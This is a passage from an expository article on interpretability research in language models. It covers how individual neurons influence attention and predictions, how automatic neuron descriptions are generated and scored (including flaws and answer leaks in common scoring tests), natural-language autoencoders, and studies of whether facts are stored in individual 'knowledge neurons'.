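2. A head in a later layer turns the stream into a query, the vector that it compares with each token's key.
3. The neuron's contribution makes the query match the marker's key more closely.
4. The head gives more of its attention to the marker, so less remains for the other tokens and its output shrinks.

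Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the marker, 30% to "Colosseum" and 10% to "is". If the neuron raises the marker's share to 90% without changing how well the other tokens match, the shares of "Colosseum" and "is" fall to 7.5% and 2.5%. The head still copies those two tokens in the same proportions, but at a quarter of the strength.

The marker's key is the same in every text, so researchers can estimate a neuron's influence on a head from the weights. They pass the neuron's value through the head's query matrix and take the product with the marker's key as a score. For one high-scoring pair, a neuron in layer 4 and a head in layer 5, they removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input only. The head's attention to the marker fell and its output grew. Neurons with negative scores should switch heads on by reducing their attention to the marker.

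A list of the tokens such a neuron promotes would reveal none of this.

### Several vocabulary meanings in one neuron

A polysemantic neuron can promote several groups of tokens, which a list of its top tokens mixes together. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) separate these groups with ROTATE, a method that uses only the weights and is guided by kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts had a median kurtosis at the 90th and 95th percentiles of random neurons in the same layers. Training produces this structure, since the median kurtosis in OLMo-2 began near that of a bell curve and rose sharply early on.

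ROTATE splits one of a neuron's weight vectors into directions called vocabulary channels. It finds a channel by rotating the vector to raise the kurtosis of its effects on the vocabulary, with a penalty that keeps the channel close to the original vector. It then hides the tokens that stand out most in that channel and repeats the search to find a different group. It does this 50 times for each vector.

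Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed one channel from a neuron's gate vector, on the input side, the neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that best matched that channel but barely changed on texts that matched others. To test the output side, they inserted the neuron's value vector into a prompt that leads the model to describe it. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the model's answers, whereas removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent. These tests show that the channels are separable, but they don't measure how the channels affect predictions on ordinary text.

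They also had a language model describe each channel and write texts that matched the description. In layer 18 of Llama, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated texts for 71% of channels, compared with 49% for the best alternative based on sparse autoencoders and 25% for random descriptions. The search for channels used no data, but the descriptions drew on text that activated the neuron as well as on its weights.

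### Why early layers are harder to read

In layers 4 and 8 of Llama, the share of channels that passed this test fell to about 50%. In Gemma, the share was between 43% and 47% at every depth tested, so not every model shows a contrast between early and late layers. There are still good reasons to trust the vocabulary reading less in early layers.

The output of a neuron in the last layer reaches the unembedding almost directly, but the output of a neuron in layer 2 first passes through many layers that can cancel it or turn it into something else. The early neuron's main effect may be to activate later neurons or redirect attention. Geva and colleagues found concepts in the top tokens at every depth, but an early neuron's top tokens may describe information that later layers use, such as the topic of the text, and the neuron may never make the model more likely to output those tokens.

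At any depth, a neuron's weights also don't show how often or how strongly it activates. For example, a neuron that would strongly promote "Rome" has no effect on the model's predictions for a text that never activates it.

### Dependencies between neurons

For a neuron that acts through other neurons, researchers need to know which ones it influences. The residual stream is a sum, so the input to any neuron is also a sum of contributions from all the earlier neurons and attention outputs. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, rank these contributions by how much each one varies across texts:

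relevance = (k · u)² × variance of c

Here *k* is the receiving neuron's key, *u* is the vector that the earlier unit writes, and *c* is the earlier unit's activation after normalisation. If k · u is 0.5 and the activation has a standard deviation of 2, the relevance is 1. A unit with a much larger k · u of 2 but a standard deviation of only 0.1 has a relevance of 0.04.

Researchers kept the most relevant earlier units for each neuron and fixed the contributions of the rest at their averages. In four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping 5% of the earlier units was usually enough to tell when a neuron would be active. In most layers, the input reconstructed this way was higher for a randomly chosen active case than for a randomly chosen inactive one more than 90% of the time. When they kept a random 25% of the units instead, this was true about 70% to 86% of the time in middle layers.

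A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 units before it, so even a "sparse" 5% is more than 2,000. Knittel and Pfister point out that far fewer are active on any one text. They also applied the restriction to every layer at once, which lets the errors build up. Perplexity stayed close to normal under moderate restriction, but the advantage over keeping the most variable units shrank as the share of units kept fell from 10% to 5% for the two smaller GPT-2 models and from 25% to 15% for Qwen.

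Ranking units by weights alone, using the size of k · u, worked nearly as well in three of the GPT-2 models but clearly worse in GPT-2 medium and Qwen. The experiment tested whether the selected units are sufficient, so it doesn't establish that each one is necessary.

Arora and colleagues trace the neurons that matter for a particular answer. They estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation in a simplified copy of the model. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough. The model preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as usual when they fixed all other neurons at their average activations, and the preference nearly disappeared when they fixed only those 200. Connections were harder to simplify, as around 100,000 links between neurons were needed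 to recover just over 80% of the preference.

The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons, of which the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The other 234 remain largely unexplained. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as one would expect if the model works out the state first. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Adjusting the activation of one neuron in a third group, "say a capital", had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and in most of them it switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

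Any such list also depends on how researchers count indirect effects. Counting everything a neuron causes through later neurons may credit both the first neuron in a chain and the ones that pass its signal on, while counting only direct effects undervalues neurons that work through others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares rankings from the two methods in its search for a circuit in Pythia-1B, which it eventually narrowed to 18 neurons. The rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024.

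## Can automatic descriptions of neurons be trusted?

A person needs several minutes to read a neuron's top examples and describe them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a human expert spent six hours on 100 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At that rate, describing all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the model would take nearly 14 years of full-time work, and sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions. Language models usually grade the descriptions too, because nobody can check them all by hand.

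### Explain, simulate, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for later work. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
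2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives only the description and some excerpts without their activations. It predicts the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Here is how two descriptions of an imaginary neuron would score on a single sentence:

| | She | arrived | in | 1959 | by | boat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
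| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "years" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "years and vehicles" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.60 |

Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts might not activate a neuron at all. Bills and colleagues therefore combined random excerpts with ones that activated the neuron very strongly, a method researchers call top-and-random sampling.

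The average score was only about 0.15. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that most of these were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the method was applied to larger models. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could describe well. In layer 10, these scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for neurons. The search optimised the score itself, so the higher average doesn't show that these directions are more meaningful within the model.

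They also proposed a causal score, which measures how much GPT-2's predictions change when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change, and 0 means the simulated activations do no better than the neuron's average activation. This score took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on correlation.

### Cheaper scores and trained describers

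Simulation needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced tests that need less compute, in which the scoring model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model is given a description and an excerpt, and judges whether the feature activates anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

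The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" only in text about money. The description "the word 'bank'" picks out the right token, so it can score well on fuzzing. It should score worse on detection if the test includes excerpts about river banks.

Balanced accuracy, a common summary of the answers, averages the share of activating excerpts that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating excerpts that it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5. For 81 feature descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

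Choi and colleagues still used the simulation score but improved the descriptions. They generated many candidates for each neuron, selected the one with the highest score, and trained a describer on the selected descriptions. For example, one neuron in the last layer of Llama responds to word fragments such as the "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". The candidate that identified this scored 0.86, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. They also trained a small simulator to replace the large one, which reduced the cost to under five cents per neuron.

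On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average score of 0.61 and the human expert's had an average of 0.55. The comparison favours the automatic method, which made 25 attempts per neuron while the expert made about three. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions from a similar describer. With an untrained simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to people, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a clearer description.

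### Descriptions of a unit's effects

Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple common property, and its description scored only 0.6 on detection.

To describe such features, the researchers intervened on them while the model was generating text and had another language model describe the effect. They scored each description by how much more probability a scoring model assigned to it after reading the altered text than after reading ordinary output. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure on average. A low score on the usual tests can therefore mean that the researchers described what activates the feature when they should have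 described its effect on the output.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) combines descriptions based on the examples that most activate a unit with two kinds based on output. One uses the tokens that score highest when the unit's direction is projected through the unembedding, and the other uses the changes in the model's predictions when researchers alter the unit. The combination best predicted both what activates a unit and how the unit affects the output. For example, a feature that responds to phrases about bidding and promotes words about war may be about competition, which neither description would suggest alone.

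### Errors in highly rated descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the highest-scoring descriptions from the GPT-2 XL project were accurate. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the description, and searched a corpus for other text that activated the neuron.

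Huang and colleagues found that, on average, only 64% of the text that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fit the description (recall). These terms are swapped from the discussion of sparse probing because here the description predicts the neuron's activity, not the reverse. The average F1, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contain some information about the neurons, but they are wrong too often to rely on.

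One neuron had the description "days of the week". It was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

A description can score highly despite such errors because the test contains so few random excerpts. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the years in the description are wrong. But if "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, five random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of including it, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score.

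Huang and colleagues also tested causal effects on tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". They selected neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, replaced their activations with those from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens had much stronger effects, so the descriptions were a poor way to find influential neurons. In the first layer, the top 20% of the correlated neurons accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

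Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in the GPT-2 XL dataset contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks.

### Scores that can't detect a bad description

A useful score should fall when a description becomes too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned this into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 metrics.

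Suppose a neuron is active on the two dogs and the cat in a set of six animal pictures. The right description is "pets", but "animals" also has perfect recall because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, and "dogs" also has perfect precision because it covers only pictures that do. Neither metric alone is enough to identify "pets" as the best description. F1 combines them and is highest for "pets", at 1, compared with 0.8 for "dogs" and 0.67 for "animals".

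The missing labels test starts with the correct labels for a concept and removes half of them at random. The extra labels test instead adds random false labels until the total doubles. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The table shows how often the scores of some common metrics dropped across several image and language models.

| Metric | Labels missing | Extra labels | Result |
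|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | Fail |

Cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. Top-and-random sampling makes correlation behave more like recall, which explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in high-scoring descriptions. Human ratings of top examples have the same weakness because they measure only recall.

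Balanced accuracy can be high even when a description is too broad, which matters for detection and fuzzing. Suppose a neuron is active on one excerpt in a thousand, and a description fits all of those excerpts plus an equal number of inactive ones. Half of its matches are wrong, so F1 is 0.67. But it correctly rejects 99.9% of the inactive excerpts, so balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A test with 100 random inactive excerpts would contain no wrong match about 90% of the time.

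A metric must pass these checks to be reliable, but passing them is not enough. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. Correlation over all inputs was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, but it did much worse with top-and-random sampling.

### High scores without reading the description

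In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (December 2026), Chen found that the way researchers build test items can reveal the right answers, so a simple rule can get a high score without using the description.

Chen examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. The main sample had 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored test runs. In a typical run, the scorer receives 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that don't, each with some tokens marked.

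The leak comes from the number of marked tokens. In an activating excerpt, the code marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. In each non-activating excerpt, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, counting even weak activations. For example, if each activating excerpt has three active tokens with activations of 10, 2 and 1, the code marks one token in each of these but three in each non-activating excerpt. In the real runs, it marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating excerpts and 3.6 in non-activating ones.

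A rule can therefore answer "no" whenever an excerpt has the number of marks used for non-activating excerpts, and "yes" otherwise. Given that number, Chen's rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions.

The rule has an advantage because the scorers weren't told the number. Chen therefore tried another rule that uses only the marks in a run and answers "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the largest number in that run. In a test planned in advance on 500 new features, this rule reached 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a small sample of 27 runs for Gemma, this rule's advantage was too uncertain to establish.

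The position of the marks also leaks information. The website's excerpts are 17 tokens long, and 91% of the activating ones have their highest activation on the ninth token, which is the middle one. A rule that answers "yes" whenever that token is marked reached 0.979. In a simulation test on similar excerpts, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others, regardless of the feature, gave a correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

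Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction also reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that it is right. Other public tools had similar leaks. For instance, the current version of the software behind fuzzing marks every non-activating excerpt at the same position.

The language models didn't necessarily use the leak. Chen rebuilt the items so that both kinds of excerpt had the same pattern of marks. The two mark-based rules then scored at chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used position, because it accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, though those excerpts may also have been harder to judge.

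The results don't show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. For 49 features, Chen compared scores on the website's excerpts with scores on natural windows, which are longer excerpts cut so that the highest activation can fall anywhere. The two rankings correlated at 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not find that the leak had distorted the ranking. But that test was weak, because it detected no harm in any of 200 trials in which Chen had planted a position cue in half of the features.

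Results on the natural windows also suggest that descriptions can be informative. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. An open model with 8 billion weights scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both gaps are large, but even with the real descriptions the correlations are modest.

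### Natural-language autoencoders

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural-language autoencoder, a method that makes the description part of the training. It uses two modified copies of the model under study to translate a whole activation vector into English and back. The verbalizer receives the activation where a word's embedding would normally go and writes a few short phrases. The reconstructor estimates the original vector *h* from those phrases.

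Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to *h*. Researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The share is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. For three Claude models, it was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction accuracy measures the wrong thing, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it incorrectly. For example, if the verbalizer writes "Paris" whenever the activation represents Rome, and "Rome" whenever it represents Paris, the reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild both vectors perfectly, even though both descriptions are false.

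Anthropic's method partly protects against this. Both copies first train on summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty then discourages the verbalizer from changing its writing style too much. These steps keep the descriptions readable and make an arbitrary code less likely, but nothing in the training checks whether the descriptions are true.

The best evidence for the descriptions comes from interventions. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's text included a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two vectors to steer the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

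In another case, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", and the model's answers changed too. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but doubt that this reveals a belief the model already had, because the added vector may act like a new instruction. Their objection to the training objective is convincing. The interventions support particular descriptions, but they aren't evidence for the many others that nobody has tested.

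### What a trustworthy score must include

The text used to test a description needs to represent everything the model reads, including text that weakly activates the unit and text that fits the description but might not activate it. The usual obstacle is cost. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people label every image needed to score one description of a neuron in an image model would cost about $600.

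They cut this about thirtyfold, to around $20, by choosing images that were likely to affect the correlation and correcting for how they chose them. If an image is ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be by chance, its label gets a tenth of the weight. About 13% of the labels were wrong, so they also combined the ratings in a way that allows for human error. This reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five, bringing the cost to around $4. Similar sampling could work for text, although their experiments cover only images.

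Researchers should use a score that passes both label tests, and should choose a description using one set of text and score it on another. They should also report, for the same items, the score with a shuffled description and the best score a rule can get without any description. Under Chen's standard, the real description must beat the best such rule and the shuffled one must not.

Recognising which excerpts activate a unit and finding the right tokens within them are separate simulation skills, and it helps to measure them separately because a single correlation combines them. On OpenAI's data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, knowing only each excerpt's true average activation would give a correlation of 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. On the natural windows, by contrast, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 correlation came from differences between tokens in the same excerpt.

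Researchers who want to use a description to explain or change the model's behaviour also need a causal test. In this test, they use the description to predict how an intervention will change the output, then compare the result with that of the same intervention on random units. Without it, a neuron that suppresses years could get a perfect score for the description "years", and someone who strengthened it to make the model write more dates would get fewer.

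## Are individual facts stored in individual neurons?

Researchers have also used causal tests to look for the neurons behind single facts, such as the Colosseum's location in Rome. The simplest design would set aside a few neurons for each fact. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a feed-forward layer can recall every fact correctly with three neurons for each possible pair of a subject and an answer. For 1,000 subjects and 100 possible answers, though, the layer would need 300,000 neurons, about three times as many as GPT-2 medium has in total.

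The capacity estimates suggest that trained models use far fewer neurons than one per fact and spread facts over shared neurons. Even so, a method from 2021 seemed to find neurons for individual facts, and many later researchers built on it.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched the 36,864 feed-forward neurons of a standard BERT model. They turned each fact into fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and looked for neurons that contributed strongly to the probability of the right answer.

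To measure a neuron's contribution, they used integrated gradients, a 2017 method for dividing the credit for a network's output among its parts. For a neuron with activation *a*, the score is

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here P(*z*) is the probability of the right answer when researchers fix this one neuron's activation at *z*, and P′ is the slope of that curve. The integral averages the slope over all activations between zero and *a*. In practice, Dai and colleagues averaged the slope over 20 steps.

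The slope at the actual activation can be misleading on its own. Suppose increasing a neuron's activation from 0 to 2 raises the probability of "Dublin" from 5% to 95% along an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at 2, so multiplying the activation by the slope there might give only 0.27. The integral includes the steep middle of the curve and gives about 0.9.

That is also the difference between the two probabilities, because adding up the slope of a curve gives its total rise. The score therefore equals P(a) − P(0), which is how far the answer's probability falls when someone sets that one neuron to zero.

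The full search has three steps:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for the same fact. The dataset had about nine wordings for each type of fact.
2. For each prompt, score the neurons at the position of the blank and keep those that score above 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that recur across most of the prompts, starting with a threshold of 70%.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to a particular wording rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues applied the method to 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as "capital" and "place of birth". For comparison, they repeated the steps using each neuron's activation instead of its score.

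| | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Number that two facts with the same relation share | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Number that two facts with different relations share | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a fall of 29% would take a probability of 50% to about 36%.

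The table's figure of about four neurons per fact reflects the researchers' choice of threshold, which they adjusted for each relation until the average fell between two and five. Suppressing these neurons was almost certain to lower the answer's probability, because the method selects neurons whose removal has that effect. Doubling their activations is a better test, because the method never tries activations above the natural level when it selects neurons.

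Some neurons must also be assigned to more than one fact. At an average of 4.13 neurons for each of 27,738 facts, the search would make about 115,000 assignments among only 36,864 neurons. Two facts with the same relation share more than one neuron on average, and a neuron that contributes to both "Dublin" and "Paris" may have more to do with capitals than with Ireland. A useful control would have been to suppress the neurons for a different capital and measure how much the probability of "Dublin" fell.

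Dai and colleagues tested the neurons on new text from the web. Average activation was 0.485 on passages that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on passages that contained the subject, with a random word blanked out. But the missing word in the first group was always the right kind of answer, such as a city, while in the second it could be any word. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on a sentence that described Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland", and much less active on one that called it an iconic destination. These neurons could be responding to that fact or to sentences about capitals in general.

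A small editing experiment changed the value vectors of about four knowledge neurons to favour a new answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, but never did when random neurons were edited instead. So these neurons are good places to influence an answer, at least in BERT.

### The same search finds grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammatical patterns. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT has to fill in "those".

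One neuron appeared for all combinations of a noun with "these" or "those", and another appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, though the search had not used these words. By Niu and colleagues' measures, these patterns were about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and the neurons were in the same upper layers.

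The plural neuron's effects didn't match the rules of grammar exactly. Suppressing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before a plural one. Niu and colleagues therefore argue that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", meaning which words tend to appear together, rather than knowledge.

The grammar result shows that the method finds neurons that influence any kind of answer, so we can't tell from the method alone whether a neuron it finds holds a fact. I don't think this refutes knowledge neurons by itself, because a method that finds neurons for plurals could also be right about neurons for Dublin.

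Their evidence on effect sizes is more damaging. Setting the number neurons to zero reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right word and the wrong one. For facts, they cite earlier tests on two other models, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

Niu and colleagues also checked whether edits carry over to related sentences. They used rank-one editing, a stronger method that rewrites part of a feed-forward layer's weights. After an edit that changed "dentist" to "lawyer" in a sentence about treating a toothache, GPT-2 XL still wrote "dentist" when the sentence had "tooth pain" instead of "toothache". After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

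The edits don't change everything a person would change on learning a new fact. But a model may store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. In that case, editing the first would not change the second, even if the edited weights did store the first.

### Different wordings, different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that prompts with the same meaning depend on the same neurons, and they discarded neurons that didn't recur. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by checking how many neurons recur from one wording to another.

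They found the knowledge neurons for each wording of a question separately, then calculated a consistency score, the share of those neurons that appeared for at least two wordings. If three wordings yield ten different neurons and two of those neurons appear for more than one wording, the score is 0.2. They repeated this with three methods of finding the neurons so that the results wouldn't depend on a quirk of one method.

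Under all three methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. These percentages depend on the threshold the researchers chose, but the scores were low regardless. Even the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 had an average score under 0.2, so more than 80% of the neurons appeared for only one wording.

Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the weights of the neurons for one wording to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, erasing an inconsistent fact from Llama 3 scored 0.34 on the original wording but only 0.04 on the others. In GPT-2, the scores were 0.50 and 0.09. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings at once raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 in Llama 3, but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

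They conclude that knowledge neurons correspond to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. Part of the result could be noise, because each neuron tends to matter less in a larger model, so small differences in wording can change which neurons score highest even if the underlying storage hasn't changed. Either way, a list of neurons from a single prompt doesn't reliably show where a fact is stored.

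Such questions are hard to settle because nobody has an independent record of where a trained model keeps a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one attribution method against the neurons chosen by another is circular, because both may be wrong. It instead fixes which weights will hold some new information before training the model on it. Earlier researchers had done something similar with passages that models memorise word for word. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports from one such benchmark that integrated gradients was good at locating memorised passages. But with every method the benchmark tested, removing the neurons for one passage tended to damage others too.

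### Duplicate neurons

A model might also keep several copies of a fact. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) use the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for groups of neurons where each group can produce the same answer without the others. "Degenerate" is used here as in biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job.

To find the groups, they cluster a fact's knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them. They keep clusters that persist over a wide range of cut-offs and that give the right answer a high probability when active. Then they suppress different combinations of these groups. In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%.

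Without backups, we would expect the loss to grow more steadily as more groups disappear. The jump at the end suggests that any remaining group can largely make up for the others. But this pattern is clearer with some groupings than with others. With K-means, a standard clustering method, the two figures were 34.42% and 38.86%.

Duplicates would help explain why suppressing a few neurons so rarely changes BERT's final choice. The possibility of duplicates also makes the idea of knowledge neurons harder to refute, because anyone can blame a failed suppression on a copy the search missed. To make a convincing case for duplication, researchers therefore have to identify the copies and show that removing them all erases the fact.

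### Influence without storage in GPT-2

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the attribution method to the 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small. For each of 20 factual prompts, with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", Balogh selected the 20 neurons with the highest scores.

Eight neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, whereas the lists should differ from prompt to prompt if these neurons stored facts. The eight belong to a set of 27 neurons that Balogh had already linked to more general functions, such as pushing the prediction towards common words like "the" and "in", or suppressing unsuitable candidates. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt came from this set, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh acknowledges that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method selects influential neurons, and neurons with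 general functions are influential by nature.

Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. In a further test on only five pairs of countries, copying the neurons' activations from one prompt to another never made the model answer with the first prompt's capital.

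Balogh's explanation is that earlier layers, mainly through attention, have already brought the answer into the residual stream. The last feed-forward layer then adjusts the prediction, often towards safer words. In one example, before the layer runs, "moon" is the top prediction for the word after "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". Five of the general neurons shift the prediction towards "the", and the rest of the layer shifts it back to "moon".

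The rise of 8.0 points is strange because, according to the formula, removing a neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability. Removing the top 20 neurons can still raise it if they interact strongly, or if the ranking ignores the sign of the score. The experiment also selected the top 20 neurons for each prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues selected about four that recurred across paraphrases, so it tests the attribution score more than the complete method.

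The experiment also covers only one small model, 20 prompts and the last layer. An earlier feed-forward layer could store a fact and add it to the residual stream long before the last layer. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The experiment shows that a neuron can have a high attribution score without storing anything about the fact in question.

### Storing, recognising and routing

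A neuron can be necessary for the answer "Rome" for at least three reasons. It may store the link between the Colosseum and Rome. It may recognise the Colosseum, so that later parts of the model can retrieve facts about it. Or it may help route an answer to the output without having anything to do with the Colosseum. If a neuron had only one of these roles, the effects of disabling it would depend on which role it had.

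| Role | Where is the Colosseum? | When did builders finish the Colosseum? | Where is the Louvre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the location of the Colosseum | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Recognises the Colosseum | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Routes answers about locations | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |

Most knowledge-neuron studies focus on the first column, where the three roles look alike. Real neurons may also combine roles. In an efficient memory, a single neuron would hold small parts of many facts. Disabling it would slightly damage a scattered set of answers, a pattern that matches none of the three rows.

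### Athletes and their sports

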